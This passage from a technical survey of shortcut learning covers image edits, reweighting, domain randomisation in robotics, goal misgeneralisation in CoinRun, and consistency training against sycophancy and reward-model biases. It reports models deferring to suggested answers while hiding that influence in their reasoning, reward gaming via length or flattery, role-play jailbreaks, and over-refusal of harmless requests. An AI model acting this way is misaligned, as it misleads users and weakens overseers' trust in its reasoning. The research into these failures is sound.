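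The 42.4 points don't indicate how large the effect would be with natural shortcuts. Alavi tried the new shortcuts at several strengths and, because the network ignored some of the weaker versions, chose a strength at which it used them. The pictures are also so small that cats and dogs are hard to tell apart, which makes the network more likely to rely on any shortcut.

### Birds with a background and a watermark

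The network was more likely to learn the core feature in Alavi's version of Waterbirds, described earlier, where a network already trained on ImageNet classified real birds in images with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Without edits, accuracy ranged from 66.5 per cent in the group where both cues were misleading to 99.6 per cent in the group where both were helpful. With both edits, it was between 98.2 and 98.6 per cent in all four groups.

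After training with the background edit, accuracy on images with a misleading watermark differed by only 0.1 points depending on whether the background was also misleading. After training with the watermark edit, accuracy on images with a misleading background differed by 0.4 points depending on whether the watermark was also misleading. The rule predicts these small differences for a cue that the edits cover.

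Each single edit helped the worst group far more than it hurt another. Editing only the backgrounds raised accuracy by 26.9 points in the worst group and lowered it by 3.8 points where only the watermark was misleading. Editing only the watermarks raised accuracy by 19.3 points in the worst group and lowered it by 5.7 points in another group. The background edit did better because the network relied more on the background, which fits the advice to cover the strongest shortcut first. Still, a developer who expected many misleading watermarks but few misleading backgrounds would lose accuracy by editing only the backgrounds.

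With both edits, ordinary accuracy fell only from 98.9 to 98.5 per cent. The pretrained network could recognise the birds well enough without the shortcuts, unlike the network trained from scratch on cats and dogs.

Stronger pretrained networks relied on the shortcuts less. Across six networks, worst-group accuracy after plain training ranged from 54.7 per cent for a ResNet-18 to 85.4 per cent for a large version of CLIP. With both edits, all six scored between 97.1 and 99.4 per cent, and even the large CLIP model improved by about 14 points.

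### Edits that damage the core feature

These results depend on exact edits. A false accept, in which an edit changes the core feature but the image keeps its old label, weakens the very cue that the model should learn. If a fraction δ of the edited images are false accepts, the core feature's rate of agreement with the label falls from p to

p − δ(2p − 1)

In the vehicle example, a false-accept rate of 5 per cent reduces the build's agreement with the label from 90 to 86 per cent, and its weight from 2.20 to 1.82. Suppose the backgrounds are random and the light agrees with the label 85 per cent of the time. The classifier is safe only while the build agrees with the label more often than the light, so it can tolerate a false-accept rate of up to (0.90 − 0.85) / 0.80, or 6.25 per cent. If the light is random too, the limit rises to 50 per cent, so the classifier can tolerate more bad edits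 when the edits cover more shortcuts.

Alavi tested this by pasting a bird of the other class into some of the edited pictures without changing the label. When the edits covered only the background, a false-accept rate of 5 per cent reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent, below the 66.5 per cent the network had reached with no edits. In the damaged pictures, the watermark still usually matched the label while the bird did not, so the network learned to rely on the watermark more than the bird. On test images with a swapped bird, the share it classified according to the bird fell from 90 to 18 per cent.

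When the edits covered both shortcuts, the network was more robust to false accepts, and worst-group accuracy was still 85.9 per cent when they made up 10 per cent of the edits. Much of the remaining drop in accuracy came from a term in the training objective that pushes the network to give the same answer before and after an edit. If the edit has replaced the bird, this term trains the network to ignore birds. Without the term, worst-group accuracy was 96.9 per cent at the same rate of false accepts.

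Alavi's numerical predictions were less accurate. Before the experiment, the theory gave tolerances of 10 per cent with the background covered and 50 per cent with both shortcuts covered, but accuracy broke down at lower rates. Alavi then accounted for one class making up only 21 per cent of the data, which makes the majority class a safer guess when the evidence is weak. The corrected figures, 3 and 21 per cent, fit the results, but because the correction came after the results, this fit supports the theory less than a successful prediction would have. Accuracy on the cats and dogs declined gradually, with no sharp threshold. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3 to 54.7 per cent as the false-accept rate rose to 30 per cent.

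In an extreme case, a single bad edit can make the model fail on an entire group. Suppose the light matches the label in every training photograph, and one edit turns a tank into a truck but keeps the label "tank" and the dull light. To the linear model, this picture is identical to a real truck photographed in dull light, so a model that fits the wrong label must misclassify the real truck. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one such picture reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Models trained on real data are usually less fragile, because a single genuine photograph of a truck in dull light would keep some weight on the vehicle's build. A strong enough penalty on large weights also prevented the collapse.

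Automatic editors can easily exceed these tolerances. Alavi tried InstructPix2Pix, a generative model that redraws a picture according to an instruction, on 200 images from each of three datasets. A vision-language model then checked whether the main object was unchanged. Depending on the dataset, 38.5 to 81.4 per cent of the edits it approved had altered the object according to a pixel comparison, though some of these objects may still have looked like the right class.

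Protecting the object with a mask brought the figure down to zero. The main problem was then edits that failed to make the intended change. In a larger test with protected objects, only 14 to 43 per cent of the approved edits changed the type of background, although some were meant to change other details. Ineffective edits leave the correlation partly in place, as unedited images do.

Checking a small sample by hand may also miss a dangerous error rate. If an auditor examines 50 approved edits and finds no damage, the true false-accept rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is above the 5 per cent rate at which the birds' worst group collapsed. To bring the upper limit below 3 per cent, the auditor would need to check about 100 edits and find no damage.

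### Shortcuts that occur together

The additive rule assumes that the shortcuts are independent once the label is fixed, which is doubtful for the vehicle photographs. The forest and the dull light came from the same outing, so they would nearly always appear together.

Suppose the background and the light always agreed in the training data. The data could not show which of them should get the weight of 2.94, and a linear classifier trained to keep its weights small would give each 1.47. A sunlit tank in the forest would have a total of 2.20. After the backgrounds were randomised, only the light, of the two cues, would still predict the label. Its weight would double to 2.94, and the sunlit tank's total would fall to −0.75. A tank with both cues unusual would have a total of −0.75 before and after the edit. Editing only the background would therefore make the classifier worse on sunlit tanks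 in the forest and no better on tanks with both cues unusual, which were the worst group to begin with.

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) prove that reliance can shift in this way in linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and Khani and Liang study the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent tends to find. Their simplest case has one training example, with a target of 2. One core feature and two shortcuts each equal 1, and the other core features equal 0. The weights on the three nonzero features must add up to 2, so the sum of squares is smallest when each weight is 2/3. Removing the second shortcut raises the two remaining weights to 1 each, so the model relies more on the first shortcut.

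This differs from the loss of support in Alavi's logistic model, where the remaining weights do not change and the harm occurs even with unlimited data. A real network could have both problems. In either case, some groups benefit. In Khani and Liang's example, removing the second shortcut raises error on inputs that vary in one unseen core feature and lowers it on inputs that vary in another.

Khani and Liang also trained a small neural network on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with hair colour and earrings as additional inputs. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy on people who wore earrings but no lipstick from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent, averaged over 50 runs. This effect is small but in the expected direction. The paper's text and table give different attributes for this experiment, although the figures match its other results for earrings.

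Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, also ask which shortcuts a developer can safely ignore, but they use a stricter standard. Their example is a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, with records of the camera and the patient's sex and medical history available during training. An attribute is a problem if it directly affects the photograph and is correlated with the disease. Camera quality and sex can both meet these conditions. A history of cervical cancer is linked to the patient's sex but does not itself change how the retina looks, so the developer doesn't need to correct for it separately.

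They prove that if the disease is made statistically independent of the problematic attributes, then with unlimited data the best possible model relies only on the core feature, and its error stays the same however the correlations change. Alavi's condition is less strict because it allows visible shortcuts to remain if the core feature outweighs them, but it applies only to the linear model.

Zheng and Makar achieve independence by reweighting the existing examples instead of editing them. An example with label y and attributes v receives the weight

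P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

With equal numbers of tanks and trucks and a background that matches in 95 per cent of images, a tank in the forest has a weight of 0.53 and a tank on gravel has a weight of 10. Like the rebalancing of chest X-rays described earlier, reweighting avoids false accepts but needs some examples of each rare combination. The theorem also assumes that every image contains enough information to fully recover the core feature. A shortcut that nobody recorded stays in the reweighted data, as it would after an edit aimed at something else.

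## Randomised simulations for robots and game-playing agents

A developer has to think of the background as a possible shortcut before randomising it in photographs. Robotics researchers have tried to avoid this limitation by varying so much in training that the real world looks to the model like one more variation. They can try this because they train in simulators, where a program builds every scene and can change any property it represents. This approach is probably the strongest answer to the problem of shortcuts nobody anticipated, and it has worked well enough in robotics to become routine.

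### Locating objects under random light

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the technique, called domain randomisation, to locate objects on a table. From a single webcam picture, a network had to estimate the position of one of eight simple shapes, such as a cone or a cube, so that a robot could pick it up. All the training pictures for this task came from a simulator.

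For each picture, the simulator drew new values for a list of properties:

- the number of lights, their positions and directions, and the highlights they produced
- the textures of the objects, table, floor, background and robot, each of which was a random colour, a blend of two colours or a checker pattern
- the positions of the objects, and the number and shape of up to ten distractors
- the camera's position (within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm), its angle and its field of view
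- the type and amount of noise in the image

The pictures looked nothing like a real room. But the target's colour was random too, so only its shape and size could identify it.

The researchers then took 480 real photographs without controlling the lighting. The detectors' average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Using two of the most accurate detectors, a robot found and picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter.

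Some items on the list mattered much more than others. Training without distractors raised the error on real photographs that contained them from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Keeping the camera fixed raised the error on uncluttered photographs from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, and leaving out the noise made almost no difference. Accuracy also fell when training used fewer than 1,000 combinations of texture and lighting. Tobin and colleagues changed textures and lighting together in that test, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of lighting alone.

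*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) puts the method into a formula. Let x stand for the relevant properties of a scene, such as an object's position, and e for the irrelevant ones, such as texture and light. The simulator turns them into an image o(x, e) with a label y, and training minimises the error l averaged over both:

L = E_e E_x E_(y given x, e) [ l(o(x, e), y) ]

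If the label doesn't depend on e, this average favours a network that ignores e. Everything in e is then a covered shortcut, much as if someone had made a label-preserving edit to every picture. The simulator also stores the object's position, so it can change the light without damaging the object. Image generators often damage the object when they change the light.

The method doesn't stop a network from relying on a property that belongs to neither x nor e in the formula, because that property has the same value in every training picture. Tobin and colleagues kept the height of the table fixed, since a single picture from an uncalibrated camera doesn't reveal depth reliably. A constant height can't predict where on the table an object lies, but the network can still depend on that height when converting pixels into centimetres, so its estimates would presumably be wrong on a taller table.

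### Widening the ranges automatically

Besides listing the properties, the designer has to decide how far each should vary. If the range is too narrow, the real value may lie outside it, and if it is too wide at the start, the model may learn nothing. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) automated this choice. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the trained system had to carry them out with a five-fingered robot hand.

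Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulated environment and gives each property a lower and an upper limit. From time to time, the program sets one property to one of its limits, draws the others at random from their current ranges, and records how well the model does. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them, then moves the limit outwards by a fixed step if the average is good or back inwards if it is poor. Training therefore gets harder only as the model improves. By the end, the simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

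The researchers measured the overall spread of the ranges as

H = (1/d) Σ log(upper limit − lower limit)

where d is the number of properties. By this measure, the best controller's ranges were on average nearly three times as wide as the ones people had set by hand, or wider.

They tested each controller ten times on the real hand, always with the same 43-step scramble. Each step turned one face or flipped the whole cube. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up.

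| Training | Average steps completed | At least half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, about two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months (XL) | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months (XXL) | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same XXL controller, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The often-repeated success rate of 20 per cent therefore means two trials out of ten. It also depended on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to estimate those angles from camera images, it never completed the scramble.

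Only the first two rows compare manual and automatic ranges fairly, and the difference between them is small. The large gains came with months of further training on more computers, during which the researchers also improved the simulator. An easier task, turning a plain block to a given orientation, gives better evidence for automatic ranges. After equal training, the controller with automatic ranges completed 13.3 successive turns on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for the one with manual ranges.

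The vision network needed randomisation to work on real images. When trained without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by only 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees on real images. Randomisation changed these errors to 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. Further tests in the same simulator, like a held-out set of tank photographs, would not have revealed the problem.

The controller also had a memory, so it could adapt to a property instead of ignoring it. Akkaya and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contents of that memory. After the hand had handled the cube for a while, the classifier correctly predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80 per cent of the time. In simulation, the hand's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones. When a finger joint was disabled partway through, failures jumped and then gradually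 declined. Such adaptation could in principle help with a change that nobody included in the randomisation, because the controller responds to how the cube behaves and need not have been trained on the cause.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still randomise their simulators, even though these are now far more realistic. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a humanoid robot trained to open doors with randomly drawn, realistic materials and lighting. Without lighting randomisation, performance on unfamiliar appearances dropped by 15 to 30 per cent, and without any visual randomisation the success rate was 5 to 20 per cent. Training with plain colours under varied light, close to what Tobin and colleagues used, worked less well than training with realistic materials.

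*VLK* (2026) isolates the effect of lighting for a walking humanoid. The success rate was 41 per cent when training used no visual randomisation, 48 with random camera settings, 87 with random lighting and 90 with both. The tests took place in a simulator that varied the same two properties, lighting and the camera. They show how much a change in lighting can lower the success rate when training hasn't covered it, but they give little evidence about changes other than lighting and the camera.

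Lighting is easy to randomise once the simulator has a setting for it. In *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, the task designer specifies which factors to randomise, and the program then redraws the colour temperature, tint and intensity of every lamp at each restart. These three properties don't include the lamps' positions, which Tobin and colleagues did vary, so a robot could still use shadows as a cue.

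People still largely rely on judgement to decide what to vary and by how much. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, and reports that randomisation considerably improved transfer to the real robot, but that nobody tuned the ranges extensively. In tests on real robots, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying table height, which the 2017 experiment held fixed, and camera position mattered more than varying backgrounds, lighting and distractors. Varying appearance did help when combined with varying table height and camera position.

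*RoboRender* (2026) argues that random colours and textures still don't match the materials and lighting of real rooms. It instead uses a video generator to turn simulated scenes into realistic footage with the same geometry, and reports that robots trained on the footage could open drawers and fridges without further training. A generator may add reflections and surface details that nobody thought to list, but only those it has learned to produce. If it moved a handle while redrawing a door, the result would be a false accept.

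### The coin at the end of the level

Training can vary widely and still leave an important property fixed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. A program generates as many levels as needed, with different obstacles and enemies. The character always starts at the far left, and the coin, which is the only source of reward, is always at the far right.

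Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its behaviour serves a different goal from the one that earned the reward. They also made the wall at the end passable. Agents that reached the wall kept going through it in all 114 cases, so they had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

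A count of coins can make this failure look like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected 59.13 per cent of the moved coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50 per cent. The trained agent could have gained the difference just by dying or getting stuck less often.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Changing only 2 per cent of levels made agents miss the coin far less often, and changing more helped further. One likely reason is that reaching the coin always earns the reward, whereas going to the end of the level earns it only when the coin is there. While the coin was always at the end, both strategies earned the same reward, but even a few exceptions favoured seeking the coin. Exceptions don't always have this effect, since the network trained on Waterbirds fitted its few exceptions and still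 relied on the background. An agent that keeps meeting new levels probably can't memorise the exceptions as easily.

The amount of variation needed in training depends on the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also found coins elsewhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the area where it could appear, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the area was quite large.

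These remedies worked because the researchers knew that position was the shortcut. In another of their mazes, the target in training was a yellow line in a random place. When the agents later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had varied the line's position but had never separated its colour from its shape.

### Changes that nobody listed

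Akkaya and colleagues tried to prepare their robot hand for effects missing from the simulator. They added some manually, such as the delay between a command and the movement, and used randomly generated neural networks to stand in for the rest. They then put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand could still turn and flip the cube several times under each disturbance, although training had included none of them. But they did not measure how much the disturbances reduced its performance, and some resembled variations used in training. A glove, for example, changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and the simulator had varied friction and geometry.

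An older controller was less robust to changes in the equipment. It had averaged 18.8 successive turns of the block with ranges that people had tuned for the original setup. When the researchers ran it again after modifying the hand and its surroundings, it averaged 4.0, and they suspect the modifications caused the drop.

Experiments with image noise test more precisely whether a network that has learned to cope with one irrelevant change can cope with an unlisted one, although the noise isn't a shortcut, since it doesn't predict the label. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes. A network trained on a single distortion did better than people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close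 to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks, each on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise. Both networks learned to handle the eight distortions they were trained on, but they scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the missing one. Guessing would score about 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70. People coped much better with distortions they had probably never seen, so broad robustness is possible in principle.

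Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reached a more favourable result. They further trained an ImageNet network with random noise added to half the pictures. Its accuracy improved on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, both on noisy pictures and on those with other kinds of corruption, such as blur and weather. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise, and that the strength has to be right for the benefit to carry over. They also trained a second network to generate whatever noise confused the classifier most, which improved the results further. This meant they didn't have to choose the noise themselves, but they still set the range of noise the network could generate. At first, it could only change each pixel independently. Robustness to snow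 improved when they allowed small patches, which look more like snowflakes.

The two findings are compatible if training protects only against changes similar to those it included. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) found that accuracy tended to be higher when the changes used in training were more similar to those in the test. When the test used corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, several recent training methods lost much of their advantage. The network that learned to ignore four planted shortcuts but still relied on four others fits the same pattern. Training a robot under hundreds of lighting conditions is therefore good preparation for a new lamp, but there is much less reason to expect it to help with a worn joint.

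## Biased prompts and reward models in language-model training

Language models allow a more direct test of whether training against one cue protects against others. Researchers can train a model to ignore a remark in the prompt that makes a wrong answer more likely, then test it with other kinds of misleading additions. In the best-known experiment of this type, the protection partly carried over to the other additions.

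### Learning to ignore a suggested answer

When a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that the answer is probably B, language models choose B more often, even when B is wrong. This tendency is called sycophancy. The models also tend to write reasoning that supports B without mentioning the user's remark, so a reader can't tell from the reasoning that the remark mattered.

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this dependence. They asked the model a neutral question and saved its reasoning and answer. They then added a remark suggesting a randomly chosen option, and trained the model to give the saved response when the question included that remark.

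Adding a remark that suggests an answer is a label-preserving edit, with the model's own response to the original prompt as the label. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, which helps with questions that are hard to check, but the model also learns to repeat any mistakes in its saved responses. As with backgrounds, the suggested answer has to be random, because the model could learn to avoid it if it were always wrong.

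Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, on 10,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities. They varied the wording and position of the remark, using 64 paraphrases written by GPT-4. They also trained a control model on its own responses to neutral questions, because further training might change the model's behaviour even without the remarks.

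They tested the models on new sets of questions with nine kinds of cue, only one of which had appeared in training. For most cues, they measured how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it, and subtracted how often it chose that answer without the cue. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two texts, they measured how often the model changed its answer. The table gives the results in percentage points, where zero means the cue had no effect.

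| Cue in the prompt | Before training | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The model appears to have given a wrong answer already | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An example gives a wrong answer to the same question | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
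| A black square marks the right answer in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| In the examples, good bets won and bad bets lost | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The order of two texts to be compared | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training reduced the effect of the user's suggestion by 86 per cent. The model's accuracy on prompts with a wrong suggestion rose from 48.0 to 59.0 per cent, about the same as its 59.4 per cent on neutral questions.

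### How far the protection carried over

The average effect of the other eight cues fell by 37 per cent, so well over half of it remained. Some of the reduction came from further training alone, since the control model improved by 12 per cent. Compared with the control, consistency training reduced the effect by a little under 30 per cent.

This is still the clearest evidence that training against a named cue can reduce reliance on cues absent from the training data. The black square is a particularly useful case because the model has to learn its link with the right answer from the examples in the prompt, which seems quite different from deferring to a user. Yet the square's effect fell from 52 to 21 points, compared with 34 for the control.

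The size of the benefit was hard to predict, and Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern to which cues lost influence. They considered a wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn to be among the cues most similar to the user's suggestion, but its effect fell by only about a quarter. Varying the remark helped, as varying the edits had in Joshi and He's experiments on text. When training used a single version of the remark, the average effect of the other cues fell by only 20 per cent.

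The researchers had thought of all eight cues, and they left out a few others that hardly affected GPT-3.5, so the eight are not a random sample of what a developer might overlook. Most of the cues also involve extra text that favours one option. A model could therefore resist many of them by learning to ignore such text.

Each test also added only one cue to an otherwise ordinary question, so it couldn't reveal the harm Alavi found, in which losing a helpful cue lets a misleading one prevail. Testing for that would have required prompts with competing cues, such as a user suggesting the right answer while an irrelevant fact favoured a wrong one.

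### Cues with no neutral version

Consistency training needs a version of the prompt without the cue, to produce the response that the model is then trained to match. A developer can delete a user's suggestion, but two texts to be compared must come in some order, so no version of the prompt is neutral. Consistency training on users' suggestions did not reduce the effect of order. The model changed its verdict 49 per cent of the time when the texts were swapped, compared with 48 per cent for the control.

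The training also did not make answers more consistent when GPT-4 reworded the questions, a test in which there was no extra sentence to ignore. Chua and colleagues used entropy to measure how much the model's answers varied across ten wordings of each question, with zero meaning that every wording got the same answer. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

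The argument for a wrong answer was the strongest cue, and its effect fell only from 67 to 59 points. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copied faulty steps from the argument instead of just favouring the option it supported. An argument is also harder to dismiss as irrelevant, because a good argument should change the model's answer.

The model may have learned to ignore too much. Its accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 per cent on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes exactly. However, its score on a general instruction-following test did not fall, and its accuracy on neutral questions was about the same as the control's.

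### Later tests of consistency training

The effect on the trained cue has held up in models newer than GPT-3.5. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four of Google's Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The rate rose by 10 to 13 percentage points in the Gemma models, for example from 67.8 to 79.5 per cent in the largest Gemma 3 model tested. In Gemini, which was less sycophantic to begin with, it rose from 86.0 to 89.2 per cent. Accuracy on neutral questions changed by less than two percentage points in every model.

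These improvements look smaller than the 86 per cent reduction in GPT-3.5, partly because Irpan and colleagues did not subtract wrong answers that the models would have given anyway. By their measure, GPT-3.5's rate of choosing the suggested answer fell from 35.5 to 15.6 per cent, a reduction of 56 per cent. They also say the suggestions in their training prompts were always wrong. If so, a model could score well by avoiding the user's choice, and the test would not reveal this because its suggestions were wrong too.

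The sycophancy test used only the cue from training, so it did not measure protection against other cues. Irpan and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a second experiment, where they trained the models to refuse harmful requests disguised as role-play or hidden among harmless ones, just as they refused the plain requests. On one test set, the share of disguised requests that succeeded with Gemini fell from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. The tests included disguises absent from training, but the results do not separate these from the familiar ones.

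Gemini also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. It answered 98.1 per cent of one set of these requests before training and 73.1 per cent afterwards. Some other training settings gave a milder trade-off, and Irpan and colleagues expect adding examples of harmless requests to the training data to help.

They also tried matching the model's internal activations instead of its words. In a preliminary experiment on the smallest Gemma model, they copied the activations from a neutral prompt into the model while it processed the same prompt with a suggestion added. This raised the rate of avoiding the suggestion from 49 to 86 per cent. They then trained the model to produce similar activations without the copying, penalising the squared difference on the text that both prompts shared after the suggestion. The trained model avoided the suggestion only 64 per cent of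 the time, little better than the 61.7 per cent from training on responses. Across the five models, the two training methods did about equally well on sycophancy.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) tests cues that were absent from training, using very hard exam questions. One model learned to ignore a distracting argument, and another learned to ignore both an argument and examples with wrong answers. Consistency training made both models switch less often to answers favoured by cues absent from their training. This supports the earlier finding of transfer.

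The same study found that consistency training made the model much less likely to mention a cue in its reasoning when the cue still changed its answer. One likely cause is that the saved responses come from prompts without the cue, so their reasoning never refers to it. GPT-3.5 could hardly have shown this side effect because it rarely mentioned the cues even before training. In a model that does sometimes mention them, consistency training may make the remaining reliance on cues harder to notice. The study's alternative method, based on rate matching, reduced switching about as much but had a much smaller effect on how often the model mentioned the cue.

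A cue can be a shortcut in one conversation and useful evidence in another. An expert's opinion, for example, is some evidence for an answer, although a test may include an expert who is wrong. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, to make Qwen3-4B more resistant to misleading endorsements. This did not require the model to ignore experts altogether. When an expert endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose from 84.67 to 89.33 per cent after training, while accuracy without an endorsement stayed at about 77 per cent.

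### Reward models that favour long or polished answers

In the experiments so far, the researchers trained the language model on responses it should give. Developers also train language models with a reward model, which scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. In the usual Bradley–Terry method, the probability that the chosen response wins is

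P(chosen wins) = σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where R is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

If the answers people preferred were often longer, the reward model can predict many of their choices from length alone. Bullet points, a confident tone and agreement with the user can become shortcuts in the same way. These shortcuts also affect a language model trained to earn high scores from the reward model, because it learns to produce whatever raises its score.

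*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to find out which training pairs encourage such shortcuts. Simple rules shorten the chosen response, strip its formatting, remove repetition, or replace flattering and formulaic phrases with neutral ones. The prompt and the rejected response stay the same. If the reward model is judging content, these edits should hardly change the margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's).

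For each pair, Liu and colleagues calculate a sensitivity s:

s = average change in the margin + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference

where μ sets the penalty for a reversal. The pair then counts in training with the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If there is one edited version and the margin falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If the edit left the margin unchanged, the pair would keep its full weight. The method recalculates these weights throughout training because a model may start to rely on a cue later.

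Liu and colleagues trained reward models based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can tell good content from good presentation, their method raised the smaller model's overall accuracy from 69.0 to 73.1 per cent and the larger model's from 72.2 to 74.2. Most of the gain came from the hard pairs, where presentation is misleading. Accuracy on these rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 49.8 to 54.4 for the larger. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so although the method made this shortcut less harmful, neither model became good at judging such pairs.

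Using weights calculated once, before training, lowered the smaller model's overall accuracy from the 69.0 per cent of ordinary training to 66.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues explain that the model had not yet learned its shortcuts, so the weights suppressed the wrong pairs.

Using the edited responses as extra training examples, as in ordinary counterfactual augmentation, also made the results slightly worse. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 74.9 per cent when the edits only set the weights, and 74.4 or 73.8 per cent when the model also trained on them. One possible reason is that the automatic check accepts some bad edits. For ordinary conversation, it requires an edited response to share only 55 per cent of its tokens (words or parts of words) with the original, so an edit that removes useful content can pass. Training on such an edit teaches the model to prefer the damaged response,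 whereas using it only to set a weight can at worst make a good pair count for less.

DynaCF identifies risky pairs during training, but people still choose in advance to check for length, formatting, verbosity and tone. A response that wins by agreeing with the user's false belief would still agree after edits to these cues. If its margin stayed the same, the pair would keep its full weight. As pairs that depend on length lose weight, those that depend on agreement would then make up a larger share of the training signal. Liu and colleagues did not test whether this strengthens reliance on unchecked cues.

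### Naming what makes an answer good

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) name the core features that make an answer good instead of the possible shortcuts, because the list of such features may be fairly short while the list of shortcuts has no obvious end. They say their method, Crome, needs no prior knowledge of the shortcuts.

A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first names five criteria of quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers along one criterion at a time. It might add errors to a good answer or correct those in a poor one, while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. As with label-flipping edits, if the two versions have the same length and formatting, the reward model can't use either property to tell which is better.

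In practice, other properties often change too. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, in which case length still predicts the preference. Srivastava and colleagues therefore add a second kind of pair, in which two answers appear under an unrelated question and the label is a tie. Neither answer is relevant, so their differences in style should not matter. For a tie, the training loss is

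−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest when Δ is zero.

They started from about 60,000 preference pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset. They kept only the new pairs that were difficult for an ordinary reward model, which left a training set about 3.5 times the original size. The table shows results for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT that compare two answers together and select one. RRM is an earlier method that pairs answers with prompts they were not written for. RewardBench is a general test, and reWordBench applies changes such as paraphrases, typos and irrelevant additions to the same examples.

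| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

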